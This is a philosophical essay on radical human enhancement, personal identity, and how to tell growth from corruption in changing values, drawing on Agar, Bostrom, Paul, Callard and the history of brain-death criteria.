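Radical enhancement means raising human capacities far beyond the present human range. Agar supports more moderate enhancement but thinks radical enhancement would be imprudent for most people, because they could stop caring about much of what they care about now. He illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over and turn them into "pod people". A review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the victims keep all their personal memories but adopt the aliens' values. They are content, and glad to be free of their troubling emotions.

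In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) writes that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, or even about being a chimpanzee. But he thinks it would be imprudent for him to become either, given what he values. His examples of what people could lose include love for a spouse and a lifelong passion for Jane Austen's novels, which people care about because of what they tell us about human beings.

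Agar also has an argument about memory, which Danaher reconstructs in his IEET article. The brain stores outlines of experiences and fills them in using background knowledge and present interests. Danaher was proud of a 120-kilometre bike ride, but a radically enhanced Danaher would find it easy and might not bother to remember it. If enough of his past came to seem trivial, he would lose the story that makes his life his own. In Danaher's version, however, enhanced people mostly could reconstruct their memories but don't want to, and an adult who never thinks about primary school has not lost her identity. The argument is therefore persuasive only if enhanced people would stop caring about things that were central to their lives, which was Agar's original worry.

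Agar's examples about couples are more troubling. If one partner became radically more intelligent, their shared pastimes might bore her, and the marriage might become like a relationship between an adult and a child. If both became more intelligent, they might develop different interests. Agar thinks they have strong reason to refuse the enhancement even if each could later find a better match. The choice is like the one between Fido and Rex, except that the woman would no longer miss her old partner after the exchange.

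Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, finds these predictions too pessimistic. A couple who love music might still love it even if they both outgrew Bach. If only one of them were enhanced, they could still share food, travel, sex and conversation, provided the enhanced partner had other outlets for her intelligence. Some marriages keep their value when one partner develops dementia, but Davies admits the comparison is imperfect, because a partner with dementia needs care and is less aware of the gap between them, and radical enhancement might open a wider gap than any couple has yet faced. Neither side has much data, and *Cognitive Enhancement*, a review of open questions about the psychology of such enhancement, finds that real-world evidence is often missing from the debate.

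Davies also doubts that the values at stake have to be distinctively human. A young radical who dreads becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has a reason to resist that change, even though ruthless capitalists are perfectly human. Conversely, someone deeply troubled by his emotions who wants to be rid of them might lose little by becoming a pod person. If Davies is right, the threat depends on what each person cares about. It gives many people a reason to hesitate over radical cognitive enhancement, but large enough benefits could outweigh that reason, and more radical enhancements are likely to bring larger benefits.

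Danaher asked Agar why people couldn't make the change gradually, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. *Weak transhumanism* likewise proposes reaching radical enhancement by moderate steps. Agar replied that abrupt change is more frightening, but that people have reason to prevent even slow-onset dementia. Davies agrees that slowness isn't enough. He imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years their marriage becomes an arrangement for reassuring voters, and they come to see their early love as naïve. The change was gradual and neither of them regrets it, but if they had foreseen it at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it. Slow change does have the advantage of giving partners time to influence how each other develops, but it only helps if they use that time to do so.

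Agar also worries that people who had enhanced themselves once would keep having the same reason to do it again, and would never reach anything like the settled stage of adulthood. Davies compares this to a beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Someone who always walked on would never enjoy the beach, but most people would eventually decide that a spot was good enough and sit down. Their choice of spot would be somewhat arbitrary, but Davies doesn't think that is a reason to sit down at the entrance.

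### Why a longer life is a different case

Agar once used a similar argument against treatments that would stop ageing. He held that a death is bad in proportion to the good life it takes away, so people who didn't age would have much more to lose in an accident. Suppose a trip to the cinema carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. For someone with 40 years left, the expected loss is about 21 minutes of life, but for someone with 1,000 years left it is nearly nine hours, which is a lot to risk for a film. Agar predicted that people who didn't age would avoid such trips and lose touch with much of what they now value. Davies thinks their relationships would then be hard to sustain.

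Davies doubts that people would reason like this, since few of them think about collapsing roofs when they buy a ticket. His more important reply assumes that Agar's prediction is right and distinguishes two ways of losing interest in something. Suppose Petra wants to hunt Sumatran tigers. If she learns that it is illegal, she may give up the plan but still wish she could go, so her attitude to hunting has changed only indirectly. If someone convinces her that killing animals for fun is cruel, her attitude changes directly, and she no longer wants to hunt.

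Anti-ageing treatment would at most change people's attitudes indirectly. A woman who was afraid to drive to the cinema with her husband would still love him and still want to go. The longer she stayed at home, the more she would value the next outing, so her attachment would motivate her to overcome her fear. After radical cognitive enhancement of the kind Agar describes, she would no longer want the evening with her husband, so she would have no motive to return to him. Davies concludes that even if the worry is sound for cognitive enhancement, it fails for anti-ageing treatment, because people's core motivations stay intact. Agar wrote in his letter to Danaher that his argument from identity gives no reason to reject radical life extension.

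The reply works for the treatment itself, but a longer life also gives ordinary change more time. The woman who replaced ten features a year would replace all 100 of them fifty times in five centuries, even without any enhancement of her mind. The philosopher Walter Glannon similarly argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable, because memories and plans couldn't connect the stages of one person's life over so long a time. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, and that old people often remember their early adulthood well. He adds that if weak connections made a future undesirable, it would be undesirable for small children to grow up. Someone who refuses the treatment for fear of changing too much to remain herself will also lose these connections, because she will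 die at the usual age and death ends them all.

### Bostrom on becoming posthuman

Bostrom thinks enhancing the mind could also be good for the person who does it. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (healthspan, cognition or emotion) far above the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. Setting aside cost, risk and social effects, he claims that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way.

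He asks readers to imagine going through the change themselves. At first you concentrate better and feel more warmly towards the people you love, and you take up the saxophone instead of watching four hours of television a day. By your 170th birthday, you have invented new art forms and listen to music that is as much better than Mozart as Mozart is than bad Muzak.

Even if a life is good, it may not be good for a particular person to acquire it. Joe Bloggs may agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than he has, but to become Haydn he would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills, and he might not survive to benefit. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman needn't be like this. The case that the person survives is strongest if the process adds new capacities without sacrificing old ones, happens gradually, and consists of steps that she freely and competently chooses. It also helps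 if she can still use her old capacities from time to time, keeps her memories and many of her relationships and basic desires, and can fit the change into the story of her life. Bostrom doesn't insist on every condition, because nobody applies such a strict standard to migration, a change of career or a religious conversion.

His main argument compares the change with growing up. An adult has far greater mental powers than she had as an infant, and very different emotions. If we still count her as the same individual, we should also count someone as the same after changes that are no more profound but lead to a posthuman life. If we don't, losing identity in that sense can't be much of a misfortune, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

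Agar answers that children love their toys, but most also want to grow up and do what their parents do. Parents rightly stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army because the future adult would be a better judge. Adults who don't expect to become posthuman have no such reason to defer to an enhanced judge who thinks little of their marriages. This works as a defence of people who want to stay human, but Agar accepts that adults who did expect radical cognitive enhancement should judge their present choices by what their future selves would know. His answer therefore gives little guidance to someone still undecided about enhancement, and even less if she faces what philosophers call a transformative experience, one she can't assess beforehand and that would change her preferences.

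Bostrom and Agar also ask different questions about commitments. Bostrom grants that becoming posthuman might be bad for Mr Bloggs if he is devoted to Mrs Bloggs and she can't bear the idea. He treats this as a special case because he thinks most people could still keep their commitments as posthumans, and might keep them more reliably. Agar asks whether they would still want to. In Bostrom's own story, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones who can discuss things that now seem more important than football. Bostrom presents this as part of an improvement, and perhaps it is, but Agar could cite the same passage as evidence for his side.

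*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a different objection. It argues that wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if personal survival matters in the ordinary way, which Parfit denied. But supporters of uploading and neural implants think people could survive these procedures because they think, much as Parfit did, that a person is just a pattern of psychological or physical facts. The dilemma seems overstated, because someone who agrees with Parfit can still care about a posthuman future in which she would keep her memories, projects and loves, and care less about one in which she would lose them. But she can't assume she has reason to care about the posthuman just because it will have her name.

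### What makes someone seem like the same person?

Parfit's and Bostrom's examples rely on readers' intuitions, and psychologists have studied which changes make people say that someone is no longer the same person. Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* describes early work by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols that used hypothetical cases, such as a friend who becomes a jerk. Moral traits like empathy seemed to matter most.

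Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real changes. Through online support groups, they recruited 248 friends and relatives of people with a degenerative disease, most of them spouses or partners who saw the patient every day. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy, honesty and social restraint. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement, and served as a comparison group. Participants rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits. The researchers compared the 15 most moral traits, such as loyalty and compassion, with the 15 least moral, such as curiosity and humour. Participants also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

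Participants rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so the differences don't simply reflect how ill the patients were. In a statistical model of all three groups that held other factors constant, each standard deviation of moral change was associated with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived identity change. Language problems had a small effect of 0.15. Memory loss and changes in traits less related to morality had no detectable effect.

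The finding about morality is strong, but the finding about memory is less secure. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately, with a fuller measure of memory, its coefficient was 0.28. This fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but with a sample of only 114, it isn't good evidence that memory makes no difference. The same person rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife's bitterness about her husband's behaviour could have affected both ratings. Because the study concerned diseases that damage moral capacities, it doesn't show whether a patient who became kinder would also have seemed like a stranger.

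If the result extends to enhancement, it is mildly reassuring about Agar's couples, since a wife who outgrew Bach but stayed loyal and compassionate might still seem like herself to her husband. It is less reassuring about the grief drug, because a man who shrugs at his wife's death may seem to her family to have lost his compassion. Strohminger and Nichols also found that relationships had deteriorated more where moral change was greater, and that perceived identity change statistically accounted for the link. They leave open whether people judge changes in themselves the same way, but note some evidence that moral values are central there too, though the effect may be weaker.

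These findings don't settle what identity is. The relatives who called a patient a stranger presumably still knew whose spouse or parent he was, so they were probably not making a claim about numerical identity. If they had been, they could have been wrong, since a family can accept an impostor or fail to recognise a son who comes home after thirty years. The evidence bears more directly on the evaluative sense, because that sense depends partly on what people care about. But what a wife needs from her husband to feel that she still has him may differ from what he would need to find his own future worth having. The findings do count against defending a memory theory by saying that everyone already thinks of identity that way.

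In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their own abilities. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. This fits the dementia study, in which memory also mattered less than philosophers had assumed. But the reluctance depended partly on how the drug was described, and the difference disappeared when an advertising line presented the drug as enabling the self instead of enhancing it. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) suggests that biases such as loss aversion and a preference for what is natural could affect such judgments. Wording also affects people's answers about life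 extension. In a survey that Bostrom cites, only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64 percent later said that reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress.

People may also misjudge how much they will change even without enhancement. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change over the next. At every age, people tended to think they had changed a good deal but would change relatively little. Critics have objected that this gap doesn't show whether the memories or the predictions are mistaken. If people exaggerate how much they have changed,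 their predictions may be about right. A better test is to follow the same people for ten years and compare their predictions with how much they actually changed.

If people underestimate how much they will change, someone who refuses an enhancement to stay as she is has misjudged the alternative. She will lose some of her present attachments anyway, for reasons she may never examine. The fair comparison is between the person the enhancement would make her and the person she would otherwise become, and she may not know either of them well.

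## How can growth be told from corruption?

People judge their values by the values they currently hold, so someone whose values have changed will probably see the change as an improvement. In an online discussion about brain enhancement, one commenter found this reassuring. The commenter wrote that people's goals shift all the time without enhancement, and that people are generally happy about it because their goals have improved by their new standards. Another commenter replied that someone who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret it either.

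The reply doesn't prove that enhancement is bad, but a lack of regret, like the contentment of people on the grief drug, isn't evidence for or against it. The definition of value drift doesn't answer the question either, because it doesn't specify whose acceptance counts.

Two cases can help test possible answers. A woman finds classical music boring but suspects she is missing something. She takes a class, goes to concerts and, after a year, loves it. A man undergoes a treatment that makes him love obeying a certain leader, much like the self-protecting preference MacAskill described. Suppose both end up equally happy and the leader never orders anything harmful. Most people would still say the woman has grown and the treatment has corrupted the man.

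### Choosing what you don't yet understand

One safeguard is to ask people before a change, while they still have their old values, whether they want it. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that for some choices they can't give a well-founded answer. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it. It is also personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences.

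The main example in Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) is the decision to have a first child. In standard decision theory, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that the many people who decide by imagining what parenthood would be like for them can't put even a rough value on that experience. She compares them with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees red, she can't know what seeing it is like, or whether she will find it blissful or terrifying. Cautious rules such as maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help either, because Mary doesn't know how bad her worst outcome would be.

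Would-be parents could ignore their own expectations and go by surveys of other parents. Paul reports that the evidence is mixed, though on many measures parents with children at home are less satisfied with life on average. If Sally went by those averages, she would have to stay childless even though she has always thought a child would make her happy. Paul finds this a bizarre way to decide. She doesn't think it is wrong to have children or to remain childless, but she thinks people shouldn't pretend they knew what either life would be like.

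Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that new experiences resemble old ones, which often gives people enough partial knowledge to make rational estimates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they also imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look anyway. This is a good answer to Paul's worry about ignorance, but it doesn't help with corruption. The same reasoning would also make it seem rational to take the obedience treatment if everyone who had taken it reported that it was wonderful.

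Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience for the sake of revelation, that is, to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that wanting to discover something gives people no way to rank one discovery above another. The man would discover something by becoming obedient, just as the woman discovers something by learning to love music.

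Callard thinks people can act on a partial grasp of a value they are still acquiring. She calls this aspiration and contrasts it with changes that serve values people already have, such as taking up jogging to have more energy. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she argued that someone learning to appreciate classical music knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. The learner's reason for listening is "proleptic", meaning roughly that it anticipates a value she can't yet fully see.

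Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains the idea with two students in a music class. Brad wants only a good grade. Jane wants one too, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse a shortcut that raised her grade without helping her to appreciate music. On Callard's account, Jane's single reason reflects both what appeals to her now and what would move the person she is trying to become.

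Katsafanas doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind, so he kept at it. Running got easier, he noticed more to enjoy, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, and they gradually changed. Jane can likewise say that music seems valuable and that people she respects love it. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson similarly complains that Callard has replaced a partial grasp of a reason with something more puzzling. Callard's critics may be right about this, but that doesn't help Paul, because their view also allows that the woman can rationally begin her music class.

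But a partial grasp doesn't separate the two cases. A man might have an inkling of the peace that obedience brings, admire the calm of the leader's followers, and struggle for months against his own stubbornness. He looks much like Jane. Callard avoids this result by calling only changes for the better "aspiration." Her account can therefore explain how someone rationally pursues growth, but it assumes we already know which changes are growth.

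### Approval before, after and at both times

Approval beforehand isn't enough to show that a change is growth. A test based on it would rightly rule out a clinic that treated the man against his will. But if he were devout, thought obedience was holy, and asked for the treatment, the clinic would pass, even though it would be doing exactly the same thing to him. We can't exclude his case by requiring that he fully understand the life he is choosing, because that would also exclude the woman, who doesn't fully understand hers.

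Many unplanned changes also fail the test. A man who despises foreigners might be disgusted by the idea of growing fond of them, then lose his prejudice after working beside some for a year. His earlier disgust is no reason to call this change corruption.

If the test is whether people approve of the change afterwards, he and the woman pass, but so does the obedient man, even if the clinic forced him. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, of a modern kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires, and they tell you it is amazing. Their enthusiasm is sincere, but vampires would probably say this whether or not a human had good reason to become one.

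People can also form preferences to fit the options available to them, which philosophers and economists call adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she doesn't care for books, but her contentment is poor evidence that she has lost nothing. Paul mentions sociological evidence that having a child can change people's preferences so that they value a life they would previously have rated badly. The parents may have learned something about children, or they may have adapted to a situation they can't leave.

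One way to tell learning from adaptation is to restore the missing option and see whether the preference changes. If someone lowers the branch and the fox eats the grapes, he had only adapted. But this check fails for the obedient man, who would turn down his freedom if offered it, because the treatment has made his preference independent of his options.

Parents of deaf children face a real version of the problem when they decide, usually before the child is three, whether to choose a cochlear implant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that life in a hearing community and in a deaf community each offer benefits the other lacks, and that an adult raised in one may be unable to say the other would have been better. If the child would later approve of either upbringing, that approval can't help the parents choose.

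Some policymakers face the same difficulty. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocated "nudging" people towards certain choices while leaving them free to refuse, wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that this standard is inadequate if the choice changes the people judging.

People may also fail to approve of a good change afterward. A woman who comes to see how badly her family treats its servants may wish she had never noticed, because family dinners are now unbearable. People can also disagree about what the same experience did to them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out that war may make some people kinder and others more callous. A callous veteran might say he has merely stopped being naive.

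Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change rules out forced treatment, but it still permits corruption that people volunteer for. The devout man passes, because he wanted to be obedient and is delighted that he is. This stricter test also excludes more growth, such as the loss of prejudice, which the prejudiced man would have rejected beforehand. It can't apply to an infant, who has no view about becoming an adult.

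### Changes that work through reasons

Another approach judges a change in values by how it happened. Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable and can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways. She thinks AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from politics, where a government can come to power by a fair procedure and still govern badly. A change in values can likewise be legitimate without being morally good.

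Ammann imagines a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same love as someone who had an inkling that jazz was worthwhile and kept going to concerts until he appreciated it. Since the resulting values are the same, the difference must lie in the process. She suggests that it depends on how far the person directs the change and whether he can slow, stop or redirect it. Her intermediate case is someone who comes to love jazz because a recommendation system keeps showing him jazz videos.

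Under a similar test, a change is growth if it works through reasons and leaves the person able to reject the result. The music learner passes because she hears things in a symphony that she missed before, and she could stop if the music still seemed dull after a year. The treatment fails because it would have made the man love obeying any other leader just as much, so his love doesn't respond to anything about this one.

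It fails even if he volunteered for the treatment. His religious reasons explain why he went to the clinic, but not how he came to love obedience. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that transform people through a later event from choices in which the choosing itself transforms them. The devout man's choice is of the first kind, because it leads to a treatment that changes him without any further reasoning on his part, whereas the music learner has to keep choosing to listen.

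Being able to reject the result must also mean more than being allowed to. Even if the clinic offered free reversals for life, he would never ask for one. He has kept the ability only if an argument against obedience could still change his mind. *Value Reflection* (Lee and Law, 2023) adapts three questions from research on adult education that might help to test this: what a person's values are, how they formed and why they are important. The obedient man can answer the first two accurately. If his only answer to the third is that he loves obeying, and no objection makes any difference to him, he probably can't reject what the treatment did.

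This test gives the expected result in both cases, which the tests based on approval do not, but it still fails in others, most clearly parenthood. Paul describes how hormones, exhaustion and the sight of a newborn change what parents care about. None of these is an argument, and parents can't undo having a child if they dislike what they have become. Yet few people would call this corruption. Thomason offers a partial answer in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book. People who decide to have children have usually spent a long time imagining parenthood and watching other people's children. So reasons play a part in the preparation, but biology still causes much of the change afterwards.

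Drugs are another difficult case. Charles, the envious husband whom Pugh and colleagues described, changes by taking a drug, but he takes it to save his marriage and can stop. Perhaps a change is acceptable if it removes an obstacle to acting on reasons and the person can later reconsider it. But some worthwhile changes may require giving up the chance to turn back. One of Ammann's readers compared this to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann acknowledges a drawback of her own standard, which would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out.

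The test can also pass changes that are plainly bad. A student might argue herself, step by step, into contempt for weak people while listening to every objection and remaining free to change her mind. On Ammann's view, her new values could be legitimate and still be wrong. Someone else can also steer a person's reflection. In one of Lee and Law's studies, people described their views and values on climate change, watched a documentary, and then considered how their values might have changed. Two weeks later, those who had engaged with the questions reported significantly more environmentally friendly behaviour. The questions may have helped them think better about the subject, but they also suggested that a change was expected, and the people who engaged most may already have cared most.

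### A chain of approvals

A test that works well for a single change can fail over a series of changes. Suppose we could place people's values on a line, and that everyone approves of any change of up to 3 points and rejects anything larger. A is at 0, B at 3 and C at 6. A would approve of becoming B, and B would approve of becoming C, but A would reject becoming C, even though no one is confused.

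Each step also passes the test of approval at both times. B looks back at A from only 3 points away, and C looks back at B from the same distance. Small steps can therefore add up to a change of any size, as they did for the woman who replaced ten features a year, even though everyone along the way approves of each step both before and after taking it. If we instead require A's approval for every later stage, nobody can ever move more than 3 points from A. Approval of this kind either allows unlimited change or sets a permanent limit that depends on who happened to be there at the start.

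The same chain can describe either of our cases. A quarrelsome man asks a teacher to help him become more patient. Once he is patient and trusts the teacher, he wants to stop arguing with the teacher. Later he obeys without question, which would have horrified him when he first asked for help. A woman wants to enjoy concerts with her friends. Once she loves music, she decides to learn the cello. Years later she practises for six hours a day, has given up a well-paid job and rarely sees those friends. This might also have horrified her at the start, but it isn't obviously corruption. Love can develop in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that smiling at someone, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't transform you, but decades later the relationship may have changed you in ways you could never have imagined.

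If A can foresee the whole chain, she should judge the first step by where it leads. Suppose she would rather become B than stay as she is, and would rather stay as she is than become C, but knows that B will prefer to become C. Her choice is then between staying A and ending up as C, so she should stay A. She could become B and remain B only by arranging in advance to stop B from becoming C, which B would resent. If Paul is right that people can't assess such experiences beforehand, A may not be able to reason like this. She might then have a good reason to take each step, even though she had no good reason to go directly from A to C.

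One answer is to limit changes to people's ability to judge and reject values, while allowing larger changes to the values themselves. The cellist cares about different things from the woman who first went to a concert, but she can still listen to her friends' complaints, feel their force and cut back her practice. The obedient man lost that ability, perhaps so slowly that no single step seemed to matter, so we need to compare his ability at each step with what it was at the start as well as one step earlier. This approach fits the aim of preserving people's capacity to value and revise, but it has the same drawback, since it would allow all of A's attachments to disappear for good reasons.

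### Whose verdict should count?

Parfit imagined a young Russian aristocrat with strong socialist ideals who will one day inherit a fortune. Fearing that wealth will cause him to lose his ideals, he asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. Suppose that at fifty he tells her that his youthful politics were foolish and that he wants to keep the money. Siding with the young man would mean he could never correct a mistake, but she can't just take the older man's word either, because he would defend his new views even if wealth had corrupted him. She would do better to find out how he changed. He might have spent years running an estate and learned that his plans for the peasants would have failed, or he might just have grown used to comfort.

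Doctors and families have to make such judgments when a patient with dementia wants something different from what he asked for while healthy. The usual answer is to respect his earlier wishes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if the illness has changed him deeply enough, following those wishes resembles binding him to another person's preferences.

Pettigrew proposes combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight, and choosing the option that scores best overall. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the man now gives independence 8 points and obedience 1, but after the treatment he would give obedience 10. If he refuses, his present and future selves both give independence 8, for a total of 16. If he accepts, they give obedience 1 and 10, for a total of 11. But if his future self counts four times as much,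 perhaps because that self will be around for decades, refusal scores 40 and treatment scores 41. The clinic could also make treatment score higher with equal weights, by making his devotion so intense that he gave obedience 16 points.

A method can't protect him from corruption if the clinic can get the result it wants by strengthening his devotion. Pettigrew tries to put the preferences of different selves on a common scale, which might prevent this, but Paul doubts that such comparisons are reliable. She also objects that his approach treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty is understanding how a future self can be the person's own.

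Perhaps we should trust the judgment of whichever self can understand both ways of life. The music lover remembers being bored and can explain what she used to miss, so her later approval is some evidence that she has grown. The obedient man remembers independence but can no longer feel its appeal, so his approval is weak evidence. But people may be worse at such comparisons than they think. Paul distinguishes imagining your present self in a future situation from imagining that situation as your future self would experience it. She thinks people can't do the second when the future self is very different from their own. It may also be hard to remember how a past self saw things. Some philosophers therefore appeal to an idealised self who knows more and has thought longer, but nobody can consult this self directly.

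Outsiders, such as the Russian's wife, may notice a change that the person can't see, but they also have their own values to defend. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. That duty is a strong reason not to force the cellist back to her old job, but a weaker reason to let the clinic treat the devout man, since the treatment would leave him less able to make such choices again.

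### Judgment as something people must learn

If none of these tests works mechanically, people will need good judgment to apply them. In *Technology and the Virtues*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that judging technology well takes virtues that people have to cultivate. She thinks fixed moral rules are too inflexible for rapid technological change, and that calculating consequences is nearly impossible when the future is hard to predict. She draws on Aristotle, Confucian ethics and Buddhism to propose twelve "technomoral" virtues, including humility about what people know and can control, courage to fear and hope for the right things, and the perspective to see how a choice fits into a larger moral whole.

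Humility would make the devout man more suspicious of a treatment that promised to end all his doubts. Perspective might help the cellist notice that her friends have stopped calling. Both virtues would make them more likely to ask the right questions while they could still act on the answers, though neither would give them a formula for telling growth from corruption.

On Vallor's account, people acquire virtues by following good examples and practising until actions that were once unpleasant become easy and even enjoyable. The woman learned to love music this way, but a leader could train followers to enjoy obedience in much the same way. Vallor's account has some protection against this, because it also requires people to examine themselves regularly and take responsibility for directing their own moral development, both of which the leader would have to discourage.

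A harder problem is that the technologies people are supposed to judge also shape their habits. If a device makes people less patient or attentive, they may be worse at noticing its effects on them. Vallor treats her list of virtues as provisional, because new technologies may call for new ones. That seems sensible, but it means people's idea of good judgment can change along with their other values, and they will have to decide whether that change was an improvement.

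## Have values survived earlier technologies, and can they survive competition?

People have often had to judge a technology while it was changing their standards. Few people in 1950 would have approved of everything their grandchildren came to believe about sex, death and work, and inventions helped produce many of those beliefs. Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for changes that technology brings about in moral beliefs, concepts or practices. History can help show whether a value survived, but not whether losing it was growth or corruption. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) therefore study what people believe to be good or right and how they act on it, and leave open whether the moral truth ever changes.

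### How a technology changes morality

Danaher and Sætra describe six mechanisms, two of which concern decisions. Technology can change people's options. When telephones had wires, nobody could reach a person who was out, so nobody blamed them for not answering. Someone with a mobile phone can still choose not to answer but may have to justify it. Technology can also make an option more or less risky. People could always be rude, but a stranger who insults someone anonymously online hardly risks retaliation. A girl from a strict religious community might once have broken its rules among friends, but doing so is riskier now that one of them could film her.

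Another three mechanisms concern relationships. Transport and the internet let people meet partners they would not otherwise have met. Email has changed what colleagues expect of each other, and in many workplaces a slow reply invites criticism. Technology can also shift power between people. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices across dealers and hang up on a salesperson. The sixth mechanism is perception. Ultrasound showed expectant parents the foetus as a separate being, and the measurements it provided made the foetus a possible patient.

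These mechanisms explain changes better than they predict them. One account is that washing machines and prepared meals saved women so much time that they could take jobs outside the home, and people came to expect them to. Another is that the machines raised standards of cleanliness, so women did more laundry and stayed at home. Ultrasound probably strengthened the convictions of parents who already thought of the foetus as a child. Others may have come to see the foetus as a patient whose suffering doctors could prevent, if necessary by ending the pregnancy. Danaher and Sætra also hypothesise that technology tends to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice and increase the later ones. If they are right, people who deliberate before a change will tend to see its benefits more clearly than its harms.

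Sometimes people's concepts no longer fit the situation. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes gaps, where people have no suitable concept, from overlaps and misalignments. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that all six mechanisms affect morality through concepts such as brain death and reproductive autonomy.

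It is therefore hard to say when a value has survived. In *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption*, a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher notes that people can reinterpret a value or change its rank among their other values. A society might stay committed to equality but start to interpret it as equal outcomes instead of equal opportunities. Or it might still value truth in the same sense but care more about loyalty. Ten basic values have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so two societies could share all ten and still live very differently.

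### Death after the ventilator

In the early 1950s, doctors began using mechanical ventilators to push air into patients' lungs, which kept their hearts beating. Some of these patients had no detectable brain activity. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) explains that they seemed dead by the standards of breathing and brain activity but alive by the standard of the heart. Clinicians and relatives no longer knew how they ought to treat these patients.

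Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, trace the years of confusion that followed. In 1955, the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients whose condition doctors had no words for. Two years later, anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he replied that it was for doctors to define death. One American newspaper reported that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another reported that they could withdraw artificial support. After a successful kidney transplant in 1954, surgeons also wanted to know when a donor was dead. Experts at a 1966 symposium couldn't agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so just to make transplants easier. In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee proposed criteria for brain death, which quickly became authoritative.

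The rule that surgeons may take organs only from the dead survived all this unchanged, but the definition of death changed, so surgeons could now take organs from patients whom their predecessors would have called living. Whether the value behind the rule also survived depends on what the rule was for. The committee may have preserved its purpose under new conditions if the rule protected people who still had something to lose, but it gave up the value if the rule protected every body with a beating heart.

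It is also hard to say whether this case was drift or a change made for good reasons. Doctors had spent more than a decade asking what death was, partly to work out what they owed to patients who would never wake. But some committee members wanted criteria that wouldn't hold back transplants, and critics have called the result too utilitarian and philosophically shallow. Still, a definition can be sound even if some of its supporters had a practical interest in it.

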